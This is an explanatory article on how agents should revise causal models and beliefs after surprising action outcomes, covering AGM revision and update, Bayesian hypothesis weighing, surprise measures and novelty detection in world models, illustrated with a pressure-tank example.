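# How agents should revise their causal models when actions have surprising outcomes

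## Causal models, actions and surprising outcomes

A causal model is an agent's representation of what causes what, including the effects of its own actions. The agent may be a robot, a computer program or a person. It uses the model to predict the result of each available action, and chooses an action based on those predictions. When the actual result differs from the prediction, the agent has to decide which of its beliefs to change before it acts again. Logicians, economists and machine-learning researchers have each developed accounts of how it should make that decision.

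Suppose an agent looks after a pressurised tank. The pressure is too high, so the agent opens a relief valve and expects the gauge reading to fall, but it rises. The gauge may have given a false reading, someone may have left an inlet open, or someone may have refitted the valve so that opening it now feeds the tank. The agent has one reading to go on, and what it should do next depends on which explanation is true.

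### Three forms of causal model

One form of causal model is a set of logical statements about actions. Its basic unit is the fluent, a fact that can change over time, such as "the gun is loaded" or "the inlet is open". The model's causal laws specify what an action or event does under given conditions. For the tank, one law might be that opening the relief valve lowers the pressure, provided the inlet is shut. The event calculus, a prominent logic of this kind, combines such laws with a narrative, a record of which events happened and when. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan says the logic derives "what's true when" from "what happens when" and "what actions do". He demonstrates it on the Yale shooting scenario, a standard test case in which somebody loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots a victim.

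The victim's death does not follow from the laws and the narrative alone, because the sneeze might have unloaded the gun, or somebody might have unloaded it unseen. Shanahan therefore assumes by default that actions have no unexpected effects and that no unexpected events occur. Defaults like these answer the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, illustrate the problem with ten light bulbs, where a state-by-state description of one switch has to cover 1,024 configurations although the switch affects only one bulb. They also discuss the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to work normally. For example, a switch lights its bulb only if the power line to the house is still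 standing. Any model that a person can write down omits some of these conditions, so surprises will occur even with a careful one.

Structural equations express causal laws as functions between variables. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. Once the exogenous values are set, the equations determine all the others. An action is an intervention in which the agent sets a variable X to a value x. This replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

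Acting on a variable differs from observing it because the action replaces whatever normally sets the variable. Suppose an automatic controller normally opens a tank's relief valve whenever the pressure is high. Someone who only watches the tank will find the valve open when the pressure is high, and could reasonably predict one from the other. An agent that opens the valve itself cuts the link from pressure to valve, leaving only the valve's effect on the pressure. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this replacement the do-operator and stresses that it differs fundamentally from conditioning on an observation.

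In machine learning, the causal model is often a function that the agent has fitted to experience, which researchers call a world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, describe its core task as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) frames the training task in terms of what the agent can observe, with the model predicting the next observation from the history so far and the current action. Some predictors omit the current action and so average over the behaviour in the training data. This limits their use for planning, for much the same reason that watching the automatic controller is a poor guide to what opening the valve does.

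In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent plans with a model of this kind, either known or learned, and also learns from reward which states or actions are worth seeking. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats learning the dynamics as the crucial first step in most of the field's algorithms.

The form of the model affects how easily an agent can change one belief without changing the others. Each logical law is a separate sentence and each structural equation is a separate function, so the agent can replace one and keep the rest. A neural network usually has no single parameter that represents "opening the valve lowers the pressure", and retraining it on a few surprising transitions may make correct predictions worse.

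### What may be at fault

Every prediction rests on several beliefs, and a wrong prediction doesn't by itself show which of them was false. Tsampanaki (2017), in *A Commonsense-Driven Model of Belief Revision for Dynamic Domains*, illustrates this with a variant of the shooting scenario. An observer believes that somebody fired a loaded gun at a turkey, but then sees the turkey still walking. The shooter may never have fired, or the gun may never have been loaded, and the observation is consistent with both explanations.

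For the tank, the possible faults are these:

- The observation: the gauge misread, and the pressure in fact fell.
- The believed initial state: the inlet was already open when the agent turned the valve.
- An unnoticed event: somebody started a pump just after the agent acted.
- The execution of the action: the agent sent the command, but the valve jammed shut.
- A causal law: opening the valve no longer does what the agent believes it does.

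Doubt about the observation comes first only because it is the easiest to consider. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, assume that sensor readings and the effects of actions are both subject to error. Hunter and Delgrande (2015), in *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories*, consider observations that the recorded actions could not have produced. The agent must either reject such an observation or accept it and change the record. In their example, Bob leaves a cookie on his desk. He knows that Alice and then Eve have been there, and Trent later tells him that the cookie has a bite in it. Either Alice bit it, Eve did, or Trent is wrong. Bob has shared cookies with Alice before and believes that Trent is always honest, so he concludes that Alice bit it. He has to compare the plausibility of a report with the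 plausibility of an action, and Hunter and Delgrande note that earlier formalisms generally could not put the two on one scale.

An agent may discover only much later that it was wrong about the initial state. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) discusses an agent that dips litmus paper into a beaker to find out whether the liquid is an acid or a base. If the paper turns red, the agent concludes that the beaker holds an acid and already did before the dip. In an extended version of the example, the paper stays white. If the effects of dipping are certain, the natural conclusion is that the paper was never litmus paper, contrary to what the agent initially believed.

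When an agent explains an outcome by an event it did not notice, it must also work out when the event could have happened. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang (2024), in *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time*, explain dated observations by changes in fluents that the agent did not predict. Their method finds minimal sets of such changes and the interval in which each change must have happened, then uses probabilities to compare the sets. They use the word "surprise" for the hidden change, not for the observation that revealed it.

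An agent can easily overlook a failure of execution because it knows what it tried to do. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) keeps separate records of attempted actions and actions that occurred. The robot can record its attempts by itself, but it needs sensor readings and some diagnostic reasoning to determine which actions occurred.

When a causal law is faulty, the agent must also decide how far the fault extends. *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, describes an agent that believes it will be holding any object it tries to pick up. When it fails to pick up a cup, it treats the failure as a single exception. After failing with the same cup again, it believes that it can pick up anything except that cup. When it also fails with another object, it concludes that it cannot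 pick up slippery things and assumes that both objects were slippery. In this account, the designer has to write the possible exceptions, such as slipperiness, into the model beforehand, along with how general a conclusion each failure supports.

Designers can also set in advance the order in which an agent considers the faults. The robot in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* first looks for an exception to one of its default beliefs. If no exception explains the outcome, it considers outside actions that it failed to notice. This order is based on a judgement that exceptions are the more likely cause. It also avoids trying every combination, which takes a lot of computation in complex domains, but it works badly where exceptions are not the more likely cause.

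### Mistaken beliefs and changed worlds

Revision corrects mistaken beliefs about a world that has not changed, while update changes beliefs because the world has changed. An example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues shows why an agent must distinguish the two. A basket holds either an apple or a banana. If the agent learns that there is no banana in the basket, revision yields the belief that it holds an apple. If the agent instead learns that somebody has just taken out any banana that was in it, update yields the weaker belief that the basket holds an apple or is empty, even though the agent learns in both cases that there is no banana in the basket.

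Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, describe revision as deciding which beliefs to discard and update as deciding which changes in the world led to the observation. They also object to the common view that revision is for static worlds and update is for changing ones. Revision needs propositions whose truth values don't change, and specifying a time is enough to ensure this. "The inlet was open at noon" remains true or false whatever happens later. An agent can therefore revise its beliefs about the past even as the world changes.

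After a surprise, an agent often has to both revise and update its beliefs. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe an agent that goes to sleep believing the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning. The agent revises its belief about the lawn, infers that it rained overnight, and then updates its other beliefs with the effects of rain, so it now expects the road to be wet too. Similarly, if the tank's inlet was open all along, the tank agent needs to revise a belief about the initial state. If somebody refitted the valve after the agent formed its model, a causal law that used to be correct no longer holds.

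Machine-learning researchers describe this second situation as a kind of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions under which a model was formed and those in which it is used. In a dynamics shift, the effects of actions have changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from four other kinds of shift according to which part of the interaction between agent and environment changed. In the tank example, a fuller tank at the start of each work shift would change the initial-state distribution, and a recalibrated gauge would change the observation mechanism. A worn motor that turns the valve only halfway would change how the agent's choices are carried out, which the paper calls policy implementation. New targets for the operator would change the reward. Only the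 refitted valve changes the transition dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, also classes changes in friction, gravity, body shape, wind and external pushes as dynamics shifts.

An agent's model may predict poorly even when the environment's dynamics have not changed. Wibowo and colleagues note that this can happen when the agent moves into situations that its training data barely covered. In their own experiments and in the published benchmarks they examined, no method performed best under every kind of shift, so a method that copes with altered images may still fail with altered physics. In their experiments, they knew which component they had changed. A deployed agent would have to work out the source of a shift from interaction data alone, which remains an open research problem.

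### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule is the standard way to compare explanations once each has a probability. The agent gives every hypothesis h a prior P(h), its probability before the observation, and a likelihood P(o | h), the probability of the observation o if h is true. The posterior, the probability of h after the observation, is then

P(h | o) = P(h) × P(o | h) ÷ Σ P(h′) × P(o | h′),

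where the sum runs over all the hypotheses that the agent considers. Halpern and colleagues apply the same formula to whole causal models: the likelihood of a model is the probability that it would generate what the agent saw after its intervention.

The sum in the denominator is the probability that the agent gave to the observation beforehand. When it is low, the outcome is surprising. When it is zero, the outcome is inexplicable because no model that the agent currently considers allows it, and the formula is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, a model of shutting down a computer gives probability 0.9 to the computer ending up off, 0.1 to it still being on, and 0 to it being on stand-by. An agent that finds the computer still on has seen a fairly improbable outcome but can keep the same model. If it finds the computer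 on stand-by and has no other model in mind, it cannot explain the outcome.

Halpern and colleagues retell the story of a colonial governor who paid a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, the bounty leads people to hunt snakes, and hunting reduces their number. The model omits the possibility that people would breed cobras to collect the money. They did, many snakes escaped, and the population grew. Because the governor was certain of his model, he could not explain the increase by shifting probability among the models he already held and had to adopt a new one.

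The tank agent is better placed because it has three hypotheses, and each allows a rise. The first is that everything is as the agent believed, so a rise would be a fluke, such as a flicker of the gauge. The second is that the inlet was already open. The third is that somebody has refitted the valve so that opening it feeds the tank.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a rise | Prior × probability | Posterior |
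|---|---|---|---|---|
| All is as believed | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.19 |
| The inlet was already open | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.41 |
| The refitted valve feeds the tank | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0190 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.0484, so the agent had given a rise a probability of just under 5 per cent. Dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors, which sum to 0.99 because of rounding. One reading has cut the probability that all is as believed from 94 per cent to 19 per cent. The open inlet is now narrowly the most probable hypothesis. Its prior was twice that of the refitted valve, but a rise is almost twice as probable with a refitted valve as with an open inlet, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the agent had set the priors at 0.03 for a refit and 0.93 for "all is as believed", the refitted valve would have come out ahead.

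The two leading hypotheses call for opposite actions on the relief valve. If the inlet is open, the relief valve is letting pressure out of the tank, and the agent should leave it open and shut the inlet. If the valve now feeds the tank, the agent should close it at once. Closing the valve would trap the incoming pressure if the first hypothesis is true, and leaving it open would add pressure if the second is true, so the agent also has to weigh how much harm each mistake would do.

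An agent in this position can follow one of three policies. Under minimal change, it makes the smallest change to its beliefs that accommodates the reading, by some stated measure of size. Under most plausible explanation, it accepts the explanation that ranks highest given its prior beliefs and how well that explanation predicts the reading. For the tank, this is the open inlet, at 0.41. Under deference, it lets a human interpret the reading or make the next decision about the valve.

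## How an agent detects that its model has failed

Before an agent can follow any of these policies, it has to notice that an outcome does not fit its model. The usual signal is surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of it. Some measure how poorly the agent predicted the observation, and others how much the agent learned from it or how strongly it suggests that the world has changed.

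### Four measures of surprise

Surprisal, also called Shannon surprise, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the observation. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The tank agent gave a rise in pressure a probability of 0.0484, so its surprisal is −log₂ 0.0484 = 4.37 bits, slightly more than that of four heads in a row from a fair coin. An inexplicable outcome has infinite surprisal because the agent gave it a probability of zero.

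Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moved the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another:

D = Σ P(h | o) × log₂ [P(h | o) ÷ P(h)].

For the tank, the hypothesis "all is as believed" contributes −0.44 bits, the open inlet 1.39 and the refitted valve 1.69, for a total of 2.64 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues instead take the divergence of the prior from the posterior, which would give 1.92 bits. Values can therefore be compared only if they are calculated in the same direction.

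*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) introduces Bayes factor surprise, which is the probability of an observation under the agent's starting belief divided by its probability under the agent's current belief. The starting belief is the one the agent would return to if the world had just changed and its experience no longer applied. Suppose the tank agent's starting belief gives each of its three hypotheses a probability of one third. The probability of a rise under that belief is (0.01 + 0.5 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.49. Under the agent's current belief it is 0.0484, so the Bayes factor surprise is about 10.

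Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, argue that a measure of surprise should take account of the agent's confidence. A driver who parks at a shopping mall next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate has seen something very unlikely, but she isn't surprised because she had no expectation about the car. She might be surprised to find the same car at work, in a space where a small red car is parked every morning. Their confidence-corrected surprise measures how far the agent's current belief diverges from the belief that an observer who started with all hypotheses equally probable would form from this one observation. In one of their examples, two colleagues both give the second candidate for chief executive a 25 per cent chance, but one strongly favours the first candidate and the other has no view. If the second candidate wins, the surprisal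 is the same for both because they gave the outcome the same probability, but the confidence-corrected surprise is higher for the colleague who had a favourite.

The measures differ most clearly when an observation carries no information. Suppose a loose contact makes a lamp on the tank's gauge blink once in every 32 readings, regardless of the tank's state.

| Measure | Rise in pressure | Blinking lamp | Use in learning |
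|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 4.37 bits | 5 bits | No direct use, because a high value may be noise |
| Bayesian surprise | 2.64 bits | 0 bits | Records how much the agent has just learned |
| Bayes factor surprise | 10 | 1 | A higher ratio should speed learning |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 6.45 bits | 1.20 bits | A higher value permits a larger change of belief |

Surprisal is higher for the blink than for the other event, even though the blink gives the agent no reason to change its beliefs. Bayesian surprise is zero for the blink, as it should be. Faraji and colleagues object that an agent can compute Bayesian surprise only after updating its beliefs, which is too late to decide how large the update should be. Their own measure can be computed before the update, but it is positive for the blink simply because the agent was confident about the tank.

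### Telling noise from a changed world

High surprisal can come from ordinary variability or from a change in the world, and the agent should respond to these in opposite ways. Expected uncertainty is the variability that remains even when the agent's model is correct. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* gives the example of an outcome that follows a cue only 30 per cent of the time. In such a case, each observation provides little information, so the agent should learn slowly and average over many of them.

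Unexpected uncertainty is uncertainty about whether something has systematically changed. In an example from *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a customer buys an unexpectedly bad pastry and doesn't know whether the bakery has hired a new pastry chef. If it has, pastries from before the change are a poor guide to later ones. According to *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, strong evidence of such a change should push the learning rate towards 1, however low it was before. At a learning rate of 1, the agent relies entirely on the newest observation.

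Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, set out the problem with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy observations. After each observation, the agent moves its estimate towards the observed value by a fraction α of the prediction error:

α = (w + v) ÷ (w + v + s).

Here w is the agent's uncertainty about its estimate, v is the volatility (the variance of the true value's movement between observations) and s is the stochasticity (the variance of the noise in each observation). If two agents both have w = 1, but the first has v = 5 and s = 2 while the second has v = 1 and s = 6, both expect prediction errors with a variance of 8. An error of any given size is therefore equally surprising to both, but the first should move its estimate three quarters of the way to the new observation and the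 second only a quarter.

An agent can learn from a series of outcomes whether surprises come from a change in the true value or from noise. A true value that has moved tends to stay near its new level, so volatility makes successive outcomes more alike, whereas noise makes them less alike. Piray and Daw's model uses this difference to estimate volatility and noise together. If the model is impaired in detecting one, it attributes the resulting variability to the other. A learner that cannot recognise noise therefore mistakes it for change and learns too fast.

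Repetition helps the tank agent for a similar reason. Suppose it repeats the test under the same conditions and the pressure rises again. If the second result is independent of the first under each explanation, the probability that the agent's existing beliefs are all correct falls from 19 per cent to 0.3 per cent, because two flukes in a row are very unlikely. The refitted valve becomes a more likely explanation than the open inlet, at 64 per cent against 36 per cent.

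Bayesian changepoint detection builds the possibility of abrupt change into the agent's model. In an example from Liakoni and colleagues, a friend walks from her office to a coffee shop every day, and her arrival time varies around a stable average. One day a new bridge opens and the average shifts. In their model, the hidden parameters of the world jump in this way with probability p at each step, and otherwise stay the same. They prove that exact Bayesian inference then produces a weighted mixture of two beliefs. One combines the new observation with everything the agent has learned, while the other discards past experience and combines the new observation with the starting belief. The weight on the second is

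γ = mS ÷ (1 + mS), where m = p ÷ (1 − p)

and S is the Bayes factor surprise. This weight is also the probability that a change has just occurred. With the tank's ratio of 10, γ is 0.09 if the agent expects a change once in 100 steps, and 0.53 if it expects one in 10. The blinking lamp has a ratio of 1, which leaves the probability of a change exactly where it was. The same reading can therefore justify a small adjustment in a stable plant and a nearly fresh start in one where engineers often alter the equipment.

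The exact calculation has to consider every possible time of the last change, so it needs more memory as observations accumulate. Liakoni and colleagues propose three approximations with limited memory, which performed about as well in their simulations as more computationally demanding methods.

An agent may not know how often its world changes. Faraji and colleagues designed a learning rule that doesn't need this information and changes beliefs more when confidence-corrected surprise is high. They tested it in a simulated maze of 16 rooms that switched between two layouts without warning. An ordinary Bayesian learner, which assumed a single fixed maze, became steadily more certain and learned an average of the two layouts. The surprise-driven learner adapted after each switch. It reached a given accuracy about ten times sooner than a learner that correctly assumed two layouts, although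 that learner was more accurate in the long run. In a separate number-prediction task, the surprise-driven rule did noticeably worse than an approximate Bayesian method when changes were very rare, because it kept reacting to noise.

### Novelty detection with learned world models

An agent with a learned world model often has no list of hypotheses to compare, but it can still check its predictions. The robot agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) predicts several steps ahead, compares the predictions with its measurements, and flags a change when the average error crosses a threshold. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) also monitors its prediction error. When it detects a change, it discards old experience before retraining. The paper also describes an earlier method, MBCD, which uses CUSUM,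 a running total of deviations that triggers an alarm when it gets large enough.

A threshold requires some idea of how large an error a real change will cause. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, replace it with a comparison inside the world model. They define a novelty as a sudden and permanent change in what the agent observes or in how the environment responds. Their main experiments use DreamerV2, a world model that compresses each image x into an internal description z and keeps a summary h of what has happened so far. The detector raises an alarm when

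KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)],

where h₀ is a blank history. The left side is the Bayesian surprise of the image, or how far seeing it moved the description that the model had predicted from history. The right side measures how much the image would help a model with no memory to reach the same description. In familiar conditions, history predicts the scene well and the image is easy to interpret, so the left side is small and the right side large. A novelty tends to raise the left side and lower the right until they cross.

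The researchers trained agents in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot bodies, then altered the environments and ran 300 episodes without retraining. They compared their detector with RIQN, an existing method that applies CUSUM to the errors of several predictors and needs tuning for each environment. The table shows some of the results. Delay is the average number of steps between the first observable sign of the change and the alarm. AUC measures how well the detector's scores separate novel steps from ordinary ones. An AUC of 0.5 is equal to chance, and 1 is perfect.

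| Environment and change | New detector: delay | New detector: AUC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari), invisible cars | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Boxing (Atari), one arm | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Walking robot, high friction | 5.93 | 0.99 or more | 13.6 | 0.722 |
| Cart and pole, high damping | 25.0 | 0.770 | 1.66 | 0.520 |
| Four-legged robot, high damping | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

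In unaltered environments, the new detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent. RIQN's was between 17 and 43 per cent on the four Atari games, 52 per cent in the grid world and up to 68 per cent on the cart and pole. Its short detection delay on the cart and pole is therefore less impressive, because a detector with so many false alarms is likely to raise one soon after a change even if it hasn't detected the change. Neither method could reliably detect the changed damping of the four-legged robot. The change affected the robot's dynamics but not its appearance, so a detector that works on images had little evidence of it until the robot's movement changed visibly.

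The low false-alarm rate also depends on the agent staying in familiar situations. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always crossed a grid from left to right and so rarely saw the back of a door. They then disabled the goal, so that only interactions with the false goal counted as novel. The detector flagged the back of the door, although the door had not changed, and its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides of the grid reduced these false alarms and raised accuracy to 0.91, but a deployed agent may not have had such wide experience. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) instead applies a novelty detector during planning, to keep the agent from choosing actions that would take its world model far from its training data.

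An alarm also does not identify what went wrong. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use the same Bayesian surprise to identify faulty sensors. Their agent measures the surprise of each sensor separately, then masks sensors one by one, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. In a driving simulator, they corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, delays and other faults, always leaving at least one intact. The agent generally scored higher than an unmodified agent, one trained on noisy images and one trained with randomly masked sensors. Delayed images reduced every agent's performance.

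With a single sensor, the agent rejects an observation when its world model reconstructs the image unusually badly, and acts on the model's prediction instead. The threshold is five standard deviations from the average error in normal conditions. This should make false rejections uncommon, but the researchers judged the method by driving scores and gave no false-alarm rate. When they rejected observations using Bayesian surprise itself, with 75 per cent of observations corrupted, average scores ranged from 72 to 276 across five kinds of corruption. A classifier trained to recognise one kind, Gaussian noise, scored 572 on it but −578 on glare. Surprise worked more evenly across unfamiliar faults, although its scores varied widely between runs.

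Rejecting surprising readings is risky when the world has changed and the sensors are sound. If somebody refitted the tank's valve, the agent would ignore an accurate gauge and keep believing that the pressure was falling. Some recent work tries to identify the cause of a failure as well as detect it. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) runs a fixed world model in reverse to infer which change in how the agent's actions were executed would explain what the agent observed.

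### Failures that raise no alarm

All these detectors compare predictions with observations, so they cannot detect a false model whose predictions happen to come true. Suppose the tank's relief valve has jammed, but whenever the agent commands it to open, an operator notices and vents the tank by hand. The pressure falls each time, as predicted, so the agent becomes more confident in a causal law that is no longer true, and it will discover the mistake only when the operator is away.

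Vague predictions can hide a faulty model too. An agent that always assigns 50% probability to a rise and 50% to a fall records one bit of surprisal either way, however badly it understands the valve. Detection also depends on which actions the agent takes. If it never opens the refitted valve, it never sees the new effect, so a false belief that makes it avoid the valve can persist indefinitely.

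## Minimal change, and why actions complicate it

An agent that notices a surprising outcome still has to decide which beliefs to give up. The dominant theory of minimal change is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It suits an agent that receives reports about a fixed world, but an agent that acts between reports needs more than AGM provides, because the outcome of an action is also evidence about the state before the action.

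### The AGM postulates

The AGM model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Revision adds a new sentence to this set and removes enough old ones to avoid a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for revision:

- Closure: the new set again includes everything that follows from it.
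- Success: the agent believes the new information.
- Inclusion: the agent adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from it together with the old beliefs.
- Vacuity: if the new information contradicts nothing, the agent keeps all its old beliefs.
- Consistency: the new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.

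Two supplementary postulates together require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is consistent with the beliefs after the revision by p.

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. If the tank agent takes "the pressure rose" as its new information, it can't conclude that the gauge misread. A designer can avoid this by entering "the gauge showed a rise" instead. Another remedy is Makinson's screened revision, in which the agent rejects any information that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

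The postulates alone do not keep changes small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an operator can satisfy the postulates and still discard all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts one of them. A tank agent with this operator could learn that the inlet is open and forget what all its other valves do.

### From an ordering of worlds to a revision operator

A possible world, in this theory, settles every basic fact as true or false. Suppose the agent ranks all possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit its current beliefs tied as the most plausible. To revise, it takes the worlds in which the new information holds and keeps the most plausible of them:

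κ * α = min(α, ≤κ).

Here κ is the set of worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, α is the set in which the new information holds, and min selects the most plausible members of α under the ranking ≤κ. The agent then believes whatever is true in all the selected worlds. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when some ranking of this kind generates it.

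The theorem leaves the choice of ranking open. *Investigations into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (Dalal, 1988) defines the distance between two worlds as the number of basic facts on which they differ. The agent keeps the worlds in α that have the smallest distance to their nearest world in κ. Suppose the tank agent believes that the inlet is shut and the valve is as designed, and that the pressure can rise only if at least one of these beliefs is false. When the pressure rises, a world with only an open inlet or only a refitted valve is one fact away from what the agent believed, and a world with both is two facts away. The agent therefore concludes that either the inlet is open or the valve has been refitted, but not both.

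Gärdenfors proposed ranking the beliefs themselves by their entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. On this view, an agent should usually give up a belief about a single fact before a law of nature, because the law explains more. The tank agent would therefore revise its belief about the inlet before its causal law about the valve. That is reasonable while the laws are stable, but it would delay the discovery of a dynamics shift.

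### Update works world by world

*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1991) sets out a separate theory for worlds that change. In an update, the agent takes each world it considers possible and finds the nearest world in which the new information holds. Its new beliefs must allow for all the worlds it finds this way.

This rule explains the different results in the basket example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, where the agent starts with two possible worlds, one with an apple and one with a banana. Revision by "there is no banana" discards the banana world.

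Update keeps a successor for each world. The apple world already has no banana, so it stays as it is. The banana world's successor is the world with an empty basket, because removing the banana takes one change, while swapping it for an apple would take two. The agent must therefore allow that the basket may hold an apple or may be empty.

No single operator can do both jobs. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* proves that the AGM postulates are inconsistent with the rule that an agent should change its beliefs case by case and then combine the results. Revision has to compare the cases, so that one that fits the new information well can eliminate another that fits it less well.

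### What counts as minimal

The main argument for minimal change, given in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, is that information usually takes effort to obtain, so an agent should not discard it without a serious reason. An agent that controls a tank may have needed thousands of trials to learn how its pumps and valves behave. If it discarded what it had learned after one odd reading, it would have to repeat the trials and control the tank without that knowledge in the meantime.

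But an agent that tries to lose as little as possible can keep beliefs that have lost their support. The AGM account of giving up a belief includes a recovery postulate, under which an agent that drops a belief and later readopts it regains everything it lost. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Under the postulate, the person must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for this.

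The smallest change also depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the designer of the tank agent replaces the single fact "the valve is as designed" with three facts about which pipes connect to which, and a refit would change all three. Explaining the outcome by a refit now means changing three facts, while explaining it by an open inlet still means changing one, so Dalal's rule selects only the open inlet. The tank itself hasn't changed, but the agent is now certain that the inlet is the cause. It will leave the relief valve open, which is the wrong action if somebody has refitted the valve.

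The result depends on how change is measured. *CTL Model Update for System Modifications* (2011) describes an update operator that compares the sets of changed facts instead of counting them. One world is closer than another only if the facts it changes are among those the other changes. By this measure, neither the open inlet nor the three altered pipe connections is closer, so the agent keeps both explanations. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi (1999) compared a range of update operations, judged only two satisfactory, and rejected two of the postulates for update.

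The choice of language can make the distinction between revision and update less clear. When Friedman and Halpern attached a time to every fact in a system that performs update, the new system met all but two of their conditions for revision. They consider neither exception serious.

### The white litmus paper

Actions create a further difficulty, which Hunter and Delgrande show with the litmus paper that stays white after a dip. Four fluents describe each state: whether the paper is red, whether it is blue, whether the liquid is an acid, and whether the paper is litmus paper. Before looking, the agent expects either red litmus paper in an acid or blue litmus paper in a base.

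Four states fit the observation that the paper is still white. The table shows how Dalal's rule ranks them if the agent revises only its beliefs about the final state.

| State after dipping | Facts changed from the nearest expected state | Could dipping produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| White litmus paper, acid | 1 (not red) | No |
| White litmus paper, base | 1 (not blue) | No |
| Plain white paper, acid | 2 (not red, not litmus) | Yes |
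| Plain white paper, base | 2 (not blue, not litmus) | Yes |

The rule selects the two states with one change, so the agent concludes that it has dipped litmus paper and that the paper is white. Under the agent's own causal laws, dipped litmus paper cannot be white. A different ranking might select plain paper, but Hunter and Delgrande argue that the method would still be unsound because the revision ignores the effects of dipping.

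Their solution, which they call belief evolution, is to revise the agent's beliefs about the initial state:

1. The agent traces the observation back. It finds every initial state from which the recorded actions would have led to what it saw. For white paper after a dip, these are plain white paper with an acid and plain white paper with a base.
2. It revises its initial beliefs by this set. Both states are one fact away from what it first believed, because only the belief that the paper was litmus has to change, so it keeps both.
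3. It projects the revised states forward through the recorded actions. Plain paper stays white when dipped, so the agent ends up believing that it holds plain paper, and it still doesn't know what is in the beaker.

For one action A and one observation α, the calculation is

κ₀ = κ * α⁻¹(A), then κ₁ = κ₀ ⋄ A,

where α⁻¹(A) is the set of initial states found in step 1, * is any AGM revision operator and ⋄ projects a set of states through an action. If there are several observations, the agent traces each one back through the actions that came before it, and revises by the initial states that fit all of them.

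Hunter and Delgrande prove that this procedure is equivalent to applying the action to the agent's whole plausibility ranking, so that each resulting state takes the rank of the state it came from. A state that the action could not produce, such as white litmus paper after a dip, has no rank, so no later observation can lead the agent to believe in it.

### How much to trust the record of actions

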